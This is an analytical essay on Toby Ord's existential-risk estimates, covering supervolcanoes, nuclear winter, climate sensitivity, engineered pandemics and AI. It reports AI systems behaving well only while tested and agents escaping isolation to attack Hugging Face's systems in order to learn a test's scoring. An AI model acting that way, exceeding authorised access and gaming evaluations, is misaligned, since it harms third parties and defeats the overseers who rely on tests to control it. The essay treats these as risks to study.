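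The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was the most severe of the past two million years. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity, because human DNA shows signs of a population crash at about the same time. Later work has weakened the case. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, sediments from Lake Malawi show no volcanic winter, and most other great apes had no population crash around then. The climate records average over decades, though, so a severe winter lasting only a few years might not appear in them.

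Flood basalts, which are far larger outpourings of lava, coincide with several mass extinctions, but they occur only once every 20 to 30 million years. If only eruptions this large could end humanity's prospects, the risk would be at most about 1 in 200,000 a century, a twentieth of Ord's figure.

Geologists can't lower the estimated risk of a supervolcanic eruption with a survey, as astronomers can for asteroids. Nobody has watched the build-up to a supervolcanic eruption, so geologists who saw magma moving under Yellowstone wouldn't know whether to expect an eruption in one year, in seventy or not at all. Ord is also wary of trying to prevent one, because the risk is so low that a clumsy attempt could easily raise it.

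### Exploding stars

A supernova close enough to be dangerous happens about once every 100 million years, and a dangerous gamma-ray burst about once every 170 million. Gamma-ray bursts are narrow beams of radiation from a rare type of supernova or from colliding neutron stars. The chance of either event in a given century is about 1 in 600,000. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from them, 1 in a billion per century, is over a thousand times lower.

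Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues two reasons for thinking the risk is so small. A supernova would have to be within about 30 light years to be dangerous, and no star that close seems to be near the end of its life. The radiation would also harm people indirectly, by destroying much of the ozone layer and letting in more ultraviolet light, which they could partly avoid by staying indoors and wearing protective clothing. Gamma-ray bursts can reach much further because their energy is concentrated in two cones. A narrower cone reaches further but covers less of the sky, and Ord found that the volume of space that gets a lethal dose is the same at any width.

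### Where the record stops being useful

The record of human survival limits the risk of losing civilisation much less tightly than the risk of extinction. For most of the 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to lose, and a disaster that killed nearly everyone would have left the record unbroken as long as a few bands of hunter-gatherers recovered. Farming began about 120 centuries ago, and the absence of an unrecoverable global collapse since then rules out, at the same 5% threshold, only a risk above 2.5% a century. For industrial civilisation, which is about 250 years old, the bound is 70%, too high to be useful. The weakness of these bounds matters most for supervolcanoes, where the main worry is worldwide harvest failure.

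The bounds also assume that the risk has not risen. For most natural hazards it has probably fallen, since humans lived only in Africa for roughly their first 130,000 years and now live on many continents and grow many different crops. Pandemics are the main exception, although modern medicine helps to contain them, so Ord leaves them out of his natural subtotal. The record still gives some guidance on them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times worse, and as much as 870 times worse using the bound based on the survival of the genus.

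There is no such baseline for technologies that earlier humans never faced. Survival may be slightly reassuring if it shows that people are good at recovering from disasters, but not if they were merely lucky enough to avoid the worst ones. As an illustration, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take Kennedy's estimate of at least a 1 in 3 chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The extinction risk in 1962 would then have been about 1 in 3,000. That would be more than four times their near-certain bound on annual natural risk, and more than the risk from three centuries of natural hazards at Ord's rate. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one of the most dangerous years on record against a long-run average, and the one in a thousand is an assumption.

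## Nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage

Ord gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. The record of human survival says little about them, so anyone who wants a number has to multiply several guesses. For nuclear war, the calculation is

existential risk = P(war) × [P(extinction | war) + P(collapse | war) × P(no recovery | collapse)]

where the vertical bar means "given". If extinction is negligible, three links remain. Suppose that the chance of a war between the United States and Russia this century is 30%, that such a war has a 10% chance of causing a global collapse, and that the survivors of a collapse have a 3% chance of never recovering. The product is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. These values are an illustration, not Ord's own working.

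### The chance of war

The first link is the easiest to estimate. Luisa Rodriguez (2019), in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, combined the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters. She estimated a yearly chance of about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia, which compound to 67% and 32% over a century. The engineer Martin Hellman (2008), in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, considered only wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis and estimated 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% a century.

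History does little to narrow down the chance of nuclear war. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and the 77 years since then without a nuclear war rule out only a yearly chance above 3.8%, at the 5% threshold used earlier for natural hazards. Near misses suggest that the chance was not tiny, but nobody knows how close they came to war.

### Soot and famine

The second link depends mostly on what happens to the climate. Burning cities produce soot, and if the fires are intense enough, they carry it into the stratosphere, where the sun heats it and lifts it further. Rain can't wash it out there, so, like the dust from an asteroid impact, it can block sunlight for years. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United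 States and Russia. In the simulation, the world cooled by 7–8°C on average for several years and was still about 4°C cooler after a decade.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled how six amounts of soot from nuclear war would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. In the models, 5 million tonnes, from a limited war between India and Pakistan, cut global calorie production by about 7%, and 150 million tonnes cut it by about 90% within three to four years. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could starve after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

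The famine estimates assume that international trade stops. They would be too high if countries shared food or quickly found new ways to produce it, and too low if farms also lost their fuel, fertiliser and spare parts.

The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional war in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, so the climate barely changed. Robock and two co-authors replied that the simulation could not have produced a firestorm, because the simulated area contained too little fuel and the simulation stopped too early.

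Evidence from real fires supports both sides of the nuclear-winter debate. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, so whether one forms depends on the target. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed in the lower atmosphere, contrary to the warnings of some nuclear-winter researchers. But in 2017 sunlight heated smoke from Canadian forest fires, and the smoke rose from about 12 km to 23 km, as the nuclear-winter models predict. The mechanism therefore exists, but it is uncertain how much soot burning modern cities would send up this way, and the amount could change the death toll from famine by billions.

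Even the worst of these results falls short of extinction. Xia and colleagues' largest famine would leave roughly a billion people alive, about as many as lived in 1800, and Australia and New Zealand fare best in their models. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that he hadn't rated the risk from nuclear war higher because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, "nor a solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". His estimate of 1 in 1,000 must therefore mostly be an allowance for effects that scientists have missed and for arsenals that don't exist yet.

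### Whether survivors would recover

The third link has the least evidence. The Black Death killed 25–50% of Europeans, according to figures Wiblin and colleagues took from Ord's book, and European civilisation carried on. The diseases that Europeans took to the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the people there, and those societies did not recover as independent civilisations. But they were also being invaded, whereas the survivors of a global collapse would face no outside invaders.

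People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so survivors of a collapse who lost it would probably get it back. They would also have seeds, tools, scrap metal and books, which the first farmers lacked. Recovering industry is less certain, since the industrial revolution started only once, in a country with plenty of coal near the surface. Much of the world's easily accessible coal is now gone. MacAskill worries that this could keep a collapsed civilisation from industrialising again, while Ord gives the problem less weight.

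None of these cases is a global collapse of an industrial civilisation, and a 3% chance of permanent failure is hard to defend against 0.3% or 30%. The table gives an invented but not unreasonable range for each link:

| Link | Illustrative value | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| War this century | 30% | 10% to 60% | 6 |
| Collapse, given war | 10% | 1% to 50% | 50 |
| No recovery, given collapse | 3% | 0.1% to 30% | 300 |

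The risk ranges from 1 in a million, with every link at its lowest value, to 9%, with every link at its highest. If the links are independent, recovery accounts for about 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk, collapse for 30% and the chance of war for only 6%. Better forecasts of war would therefore do little to narrow the range, but halving the chance of war would still halve the existential risk.

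The links are probably not independent, though, because a war severe enough to bring down civilisation everywhere would probably also leave the worst conditions for rebuilding it.

### Arsenals after New START

New START was the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Ord recalled that Donald Trump meant to let it lapse at the end of his first term and that the incoming Biden administration renewed it at the last minute. The treaty allowed only one extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

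The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and the number had been falling since. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 in January 2025, some 9,600 of them in military stockpiles. It estimated that China had at least 600, up from about 500 a year before. In 2024, Ord predicted that stockpiles would most likely grow again, "perhaps a long way". He also noted that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after providing about 45% of the field's funding.

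Larger arsenals matter most for the second link. The damage may not grow in proportion to the number of warheads, since the first few thousand would already hit most of the big cities, and extra ones aimed at missile silos would burn much less. But Ord's reassurance applied to "current arsenals" and is weaker for larger ones.

### How far the climate could warm

Ord splits the problem of climate change, which has no single initial event, into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will produce, and how much damage the warming will do.

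Climate scientists have often described future emissions with four "pathways", numbered by the strength of the greenhouse effect in 2100. Many of the direst predictions assume the highest, RCP 8.5. Ord said in 2024 that the world was clearly not on that path and was heading somewhere between the two lowest.

The second step depends on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from doubling the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change as well. These feedbacks raise the figure and make it hard to calculate. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C, which had barely changed in forty years. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity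 above 4.5°C. Much of the existential risk came from these higher sensitivities. The IPCC has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and now considers it 95% likely that the sensitivity is below 5°C.

Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the two steps fit together as

eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 280)

where S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is the pre-industrial level. RCP 8.5 reaches about 936 parts per million in 2100. With a sensitivity of 4.5°C, the top of the old likely range, that gives 7.8°C. The second-lowest pathway reaches about 538, which gives 4.2°C with the same sensitivity and 3.8°C with the new upper value of 4°C. (This counts only carbon dioxide, and the full warming would take centuries.) Most of the improvement in the bad case therefore comes from lower emissions, and much less from the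 narrower range.

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming this century on current policies, and 2.3–2.5°C if countries carry out their latest pledges. The researcher John Halstead had earlier made a similar estimate. His summary, *Climate change and longtermism*, gives about 2.7°C as the most likely outcome on current policy, with a 5% chance of 4°C. His book-length report on climate change as a threat to the long-term future, *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), is on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. It puts the chance of 6°C, which once seemed to be above 10%, at well below 1%.

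If people burned all the fossil fuels, Halstead estimates that the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. Wiblin and colleagues cite a higher range from Ord's book, 9–13°C by 2300. Halstead finds it hard to see how people would plausibly burn that much, because it would take big advances in coal mining, which hardly anyone is pursuing, and a dramatic slowdown in low-carbon technologies that governments already support.

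### From warming to catastrophe

Ord looked for ways the climate could kill everyone directly. In a runaway greenhouse effect, the oceans would evaporate and the Earth would become like Venus. He found a good paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this without a brighter Sun. A "moist greenhouse" would stop earlier but could still add about 40°C. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this probably can't happen either, but that scientists are less sure and some models suggest it might.

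Short of that, the third step depends mostly on farming, heat and politics. Suppose only warming above 6°C were dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If the chance of that much warming were 10%, a total risk of 1 in 1,000 would require a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe at that temperature. If the chance of that much warming is 0.5%, which fits "well below 1%", the same total requires a 1 in 5 chance. Someone who keeps the 1 in 1,000 estimate now that extreme warming looks less likely has to believe either that extreme warming is much more dangerous than they needed to believe before, or that moderate warming carries some of the risk.

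The philosopher David Thorstad argues that 1 in 1,000 is much too high. He worked alongside Greaves at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and now teaches at Vanderbilt University. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *David Thorstad*, he says he doesn't think existential risk is very high in general and that the turn towards it moved effective altruists away from work backed by better evidence. His blog series "Exaggerating the risks" starts with climate change because he considers it one of the easiest risks to study empirically.

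He objects that Ord's chapter on climate goes through the ways warming might end humanity's prospects, finds none that is likely to do so, and still gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. He contrasts this with Halstead's report, which goes through the evidence in far more detail. Halstead struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000, even over all time, and put the indirect risk at about the same level. He points out that humans have lived through dramatic climate changes over the last 300,000 years and that their ancestors survived when the world was about 4°C warmer.

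Thorstad says the worst cases worry him a good deal, but he thinks even these are very unlikely to cause extinction. Ord's figure, however, also covers a collapse from which nobody recovers. As with natural hazards, the survival of early humans provides little evidence about the risk of such a collapse.

The best reply from Thorstad's critics is that climate change could do most of its harm through wars, mass migration and failing states. Economic models usually omit these because they are hard to model, and a model that omits war can't estimate the chance that warming leads to one. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, argues that scientists neglect such outcomes, and he and his colleagues called for more research on them in a paper that Bove (2022) reported on in *Start considering the worst-case 'mass extinction' scenarios of climate change*. In a later chapter, Kemp (2023) argues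 that climate change is hard to separate from the other ways people are damaging the planet, and that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question. *Existential Change* adds that some authors answer an easier question, such as whether the Earth would become uninhabitable, and treat that as settling the harder one.

The reply shows that Halstead's low figures are less certain than they look, but not that the risk is high, because a mechanism missing from his estimates could turn out to be weak. Halstead denies that societies are so sensitive that a mild change in climate would set off a cascade of failures, and he says that treating cascades separately wouldn't change his conclusions.

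Part of the disagreement is about how to classify indirect effects. If a drought starts a nuclear war, the loss could be counted under climate change or nuclear war, and counting it under both would inflate the total. According to a reader's quotation under *Climate change problem profile*, 80,000 Hours guesses that climate change adds about 1 in 1,000 to existential risk indirectly, by making other dangers worse. That is as large as Ord's entire estimate for climate change. Thorstad's case that 1 in 1,000 is too high looks convincing if only direct effects count. The figure is possible if indirect effects are included, but nobody has yet shown the steps that would lead to it.

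### Other environmental damage

Ord's category of other environmental damage includes overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that Ord's estimate for this category equaled those for nuclear war and climate change, and was ten times higher than the one for "naturally" arising pandemics. He suspected that the estimate was too high, but thought that if it was right, the risks from nuclear war and climate change were probably above 1 in 1,000. He admitted that he had no real argument for these views and had spent especially little time on the subject.

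His doubts about the comparison with pandemics are even weaker, as he recognised. A feeling that natural pandemics are a big deal doesn't distinguish a disease that kills millions from one that ends humanity's prospects, and humanity's long survival suggests that diseases of the second kind are rare.

Some evidence supports his view on biodiversity. Wiblin and colleagues cite an estimate that losing every pollinator, honeybees included, would reduce global crop production by only 3 to 8 per cent. This loss would be terrible for wildlife and many farmers, but the drop in production would be far smaller than the 90 per cent fall in the worst nuclear-winter simulation. Resource shortages also tend to build up over years, which gives people time to find substitutes or use less.

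In Ord's defence, the row covers several dangers, including ecological failures that nobody understands well, and each could have a risk well below 1 in 1,000. If Kemp is right that these dangers can't easily be separated from climate change, the two environmental rows are better combined into a single risk of about 1 in 500.

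## Engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence

Engineered pandemics and unaligned AI make up about 70% of the summed risk in Ord's table. There are no past cases to count, so any estimate depends on arguments about what people will be able to build, who will use it, and whether anyone will stop them in time.

### Why engineered diseases rank so far above natural ones

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 300 times his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. When Koehler asked him to explain the gap, he first cited the record of human survival, which keeps the natural figure low. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that natural diseases evolve to spread and kill their hosts only insofar as that helps them spread, whereas a disease designed as a weapon is meant to kill.

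Killing everyone would still be very hard. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and get past detection and treatment. Nearly all the species that disease is known to have driven extinct are amphibians, and the only mammal the paper mentions is a rat on Christmas Island. Even the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98% of their population after Europeans arrived, did not die out.

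Accidents are the best documented danger. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe, and it leaked again two weeks after the facility got its licence back. Ord said in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid had also come from a laboratory. But he doesn't think accidents account for much of his 1 in 30. Scientists sometimes make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that the result is somewhat worse than its wild relatives, not thousands of times worse. In the 2024 talk he listed this research among the sources of extreme pandemics that worried him most when he wrote the book. The two statements are consistent only if most extreme pandemics would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

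States have put far more effort into biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which a state used, or may have used, them. The Soviet Union continued its programme for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. In 2017 the convention's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that polices chemical weapons had a budget of around $77 million. But governments usually want their own people to survive, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a weapon that could end humanity.

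Ord guesses that most of the risk over the century comes from small groups who want to kill everyone. One such group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, sought biological weapons for that purpose, but neither it nor any similar group has had the ability to kill everyone. Ord expects that ability to spread. He says students were able to repeat some recent breakthroughs in genetics about a year after leading scientists first made them, so the number of people who could misuse such techniques may grow by a factor of thousands or millions.

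A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that one capable person in 100 million would try to end humanity (an invented rate). Among N capable people, the chance that at least one would try is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^N

The chance of an attempt is 1 in 100,000 with 1,000 capable people and 9.5% with 10 million. That is an almost ten thousandfold increase, even if the motive remains just as rare.

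An attempt can still fail. If all of Ord's 1 in 30 risk came from ten serious attempts over the century, each would need about a 1 in 300 chance of destroying humanity's potential. The spread of skills he describes makes attempts more likely, but it gives much less reason to think that one would succeed on that scale.

### Estimates from historical data

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in several ways. One estimate came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. They considered that figure subjective and unreliable, so they also built models from historical data.

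For pandemics that start in research, "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" uses an earlier assessment, which put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in American laboratories at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. It then assumes that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end humanity's prospects, a figure described there as "somewhat arbitrary".

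For terrorism and war, they used a power law. In the data on past attacks and wars, the number of events falls steadily as the death toll rises, and the share that kill more than x people is roughly

x^(−k)

For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, k is about 0.5, so an attack ten times as deadly is about three times as rare. The share of attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people is (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5), or 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that one this deadly would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, k is 0.41 and a new war begins about every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would account for a tenth of wars this deadly, and again that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

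| Basis of the estimate | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics from research | 0.000002% to 0.00008% | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Terrorism | 0.00014% | 1 in 7,000 |
| War | 0.00005% | 1 in 20,000 |

Ord's 1 in 30 is around 240 times the highest of these figures and 20,000 times the lowest.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their calculations are fragile. If k for terrorism were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the estimated risk would be nine times as high. The power law also has to be extrapolated from attacks that harmed at most thousands of people to one that kills billions, and the pattern may not hold that far. If 1 in 100 pandemics caused by research were existential instead of 1 in 10,000, the estimated risk from research would be a hundred times as high.

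More importantly, the models project past rates forward. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that this misses the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which is also the change that worries Ord. The gap between their figures and his therefore mostly reflects how much he expects technology to increase the risk.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks the risk from engineered pandemics is far lower than Ord estimates. In *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, he says his earlier posts gave about a dozen reasons for doubt, and he asks whether the arguments for a high risk are strong enough to overcome them. He notes that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that even these low estimates have little credible support.

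He may be right on both counts, but if the low estimates have little support, they are poor evidence that Ord's is too high. The remaining arguments against Ord's estimate are the difficulty of killing everyone and Thorstad's claim that experts widely consider the existential risk from biology this century to be quite low.

Ord's critics say that his evidence about expert opinion comes from only a few groups of researchers. They also think that at least one of the sceptical experts was talking about the near term, whereas Ord's estimate covers a hundred years of technical progress. Someone could consistently believe that no terrorist will engineer a pandemic in the next decade and that the danger by 2100 is serious.

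Secrecy makes the dispute unusually hard to resolve, because a sceptic can list the obstacles in public, while anyone who knows a way round them has a good reason to keep quiet. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had to bite his tongue "quite a lot" when he wrote the chapter. He also admitted that outsiders shouldn't simply trust people who claim to have heard frightening things. To a reader without access to the private arguments, 1 in 30 looks high. But the historical models can't serve as an upper limit, since they leave out the new technology.

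### Whether AI helps novices

Ord's argument depends on the spread of skills, which language models could speed up. In 2024 he said that they were already doing so, and that they would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities from future systems. Grey and Segerie (2025) suggest in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts.

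Direct evidence is limited so far. The research group Active Site ran a randomised laboratory trial with models from mid-2025. Novices with access to the models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks than novices with only the internet. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, because following written advice is different from having practical skill. It is weaker evidence about 2026 models, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable trial.

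In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If AI mainly helps people who already have money and expertise, it increases the danger from states more than from the small groups that Ord worries about most.

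Defences may also improve. Ord is excited about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal an unknown disease before anyone has symptoms, and about better filters and germicidal lamps to clean indoor air. Both would work against new pathogens without helping an attacker. But they cost money, and he found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain after Covid and even worse in the United States.

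### Ord's two guesses about AI

Ord puts the chance that AI surpasses humanity this century at 50%, which is close to what AI experts and the public said in the surveys he had seen. He thinks anyone with a very different figure has to explain why. His 20% chance that humanity then loses control is much more of a judgement call. Multiplying the two gives his estimate of 1 in 10. Humans control the planet because of their intelligence and their ability to work together, and a more intelligent system could take that position from them. Ord says the people trying to make such systems share human values find the work extremely difficult and are not that hopeful.

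Koehler objected that it is already a strong claim to give a 1 in 5 chance to a disaster that nobody wants and that people would cause themselves. Ord thought this objection had some merit, since people would presumably refuse to switch on a machine that was certain to destroy them. He worries more about cases where the danger remains uncertain. If some developers put the risk at 50%, some at 20% and some at 2%, those who say 2% will go ahead. Governments also built nuclear weapons knowing full well what they could do.

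Ord isn't firmly committed to his 10% estimate for AI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% would not be an unreasonable estimate, and that people should do much the same things in either case. Either estimate justifies taking AI seriously, but the difference matters under his rule for dividing a budget in proportion to risk. At 2%, AI's share would fall from 53% to about 18%, and engineered pandemics would get more.

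### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the problem into smaller pieces. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

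He worries that such a system might seek power in ways its makers never intended, because power is useful for almost any goal. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true:

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
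| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found it hardest to judge how difficult safe systems would be to build compared with unsafe ones. Developers might make substantial progress by training systems not to seek power in ways people can observe. But a system with the goal of being used would have a reason to behave well during tests.

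He gives an analogy to explain why people might use a dangerous system. In it, scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. The scientists know the chimpanzees might seize power if they got the chance. Someone would still use them in the next pandemic, and politicians and companies that refused to use them would lose to those that did.

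A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a disaster of that size would fall far short of the loss of all human control. Carlsmith expects people to notice many failures and correct them, with product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He thinks smaller incidents, or "warning shots", would probably come first, but he doubts they would be enough. People have known about climate change for decades without solving it, and training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect.

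In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate claims. Keeping his other figures unchanged, certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 would raise the product only to 7.9%, and certainty about the incentives to build them as well would raise it to 9.9%. Unless he had become almost certain of both, he must have grown more pessimistic about whether people can make such systems safe or correct them in time, or about routes to disaster that the six claims leave out.

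### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Many critics think a chain like this biases the estimate downward. People rarely give any claim a probability close to 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the product. Ten claims at 90% each come to only 35%. People may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier claims were true. Someone who pictures a world where safe AI systems are much harder to build, and where AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, should probably be more worried about what comes next than someone judging from today's position. And a catastrophe could skip one of the steps, which is why Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5%.

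*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the report's chain of premises for focusing on how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Suppose that safety requires a technical solution, its adoption by every leading developer, and lasting protection against careless newcomers. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of safety is 51%, and the risk is 49%. With this framing, reluctance to assign high probabilities makes the estimated risk much higher instead of lower.

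Carlsmith accepts that these biases are real, but replies that a shorter argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can obscure how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many. He also restates the argument with fewer steps, and in terms of things going well, and tries to keep his answers consistent. This is the right kind of check, although someone who knows the answer from one version can easily make the others match.

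Carlsmith also had reasons to think his estimate might be too high. The scenario felt to him like a very specific way for things to go, and such predictions are usually wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had the opposite concern, that a 5% risk meant an "awful lot of confidence" that no such disaster would happen.

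The AI researcher Rohin Shah estimated the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain himself before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% and later thought 4% was closer. The agreement suggests that Carlsmith's inputs were not unusual, but it does little to answer the complaint about long chains, because Shah used the same chain.

### What has happened to Ord's reassurances

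Ord's verdict on AI in 2024 was mixed, partly because he found it reassuring that language models were not inherently agents and that, since they learned from human writing, their abilities might level off near the human level.

Ord expected people to turn language models into powerful agents. He hoped that a laboratory might first build an advanced system that wasn't an agent and use it to make agents safer, or that governments might ban advanced agents but allow other advanced systems. Neither has happened, and companies have built agents that can do longer and longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers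 estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Some of these agents have also done things that nobody authorised. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot threatened a journalist with revenge, and Ord could fairly say it was only simulating a character who makes threats. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

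Language models still need not be agents, but this is no longer much comfort. However, METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. It was not an attempt to take control from humanity. OpenAI discovered what had happened and later paused some of its training. This is the kind of warning shot that Carlsmith expected, and some evidence that people can still correct failures in systems at this level.

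Recent results also count against the idea that AI abilities would level off. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many included proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

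Progress remains uneven. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Ord had also said that new training methods might take models past human ability, though perhaps more slowly. That could still be true in fields where human writing gives little guidance and experiments are slow.

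Another of Ord's 2024 points has held up better. He noted that the game-playing systems of the 2010s had no information about human values, whereas language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about them. He thought the remaining problem was to make the systems care. The Hugging Face attack fits that description, since a model can recognize that breaking into a company is wrong and do it anyway.

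These developments most directly affect Ord's estimate of a 50% chance that AI surpasses humanity this century, which now looks low. If it were 90% and his 20% chance of then losing control stayed the same, his estimate of the risk from AI would rise from 10% to 18%, and his total from about 18% to 25%. The 20% is harder to revise. Unauthorised attacks are a reason to raise it, but not very far, because people caught them before the systems were more capable.

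## How other forecasters' estimates compare

Published estimates of the risk to humanity over the next century or so run from about 1% to 50%, but many measure different things. Aird's database collects most of the older ones. The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), gave humans a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. The median participant in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. MacAskill put existential risk this century at about 1% in 2019–20.

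Later estimates mostly come from groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the next year it held a smaller study in which people worried about AI worked with sceptics. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a running question on extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports its value as of March 2026.

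| Source | Date | Event | Period | Any cause | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
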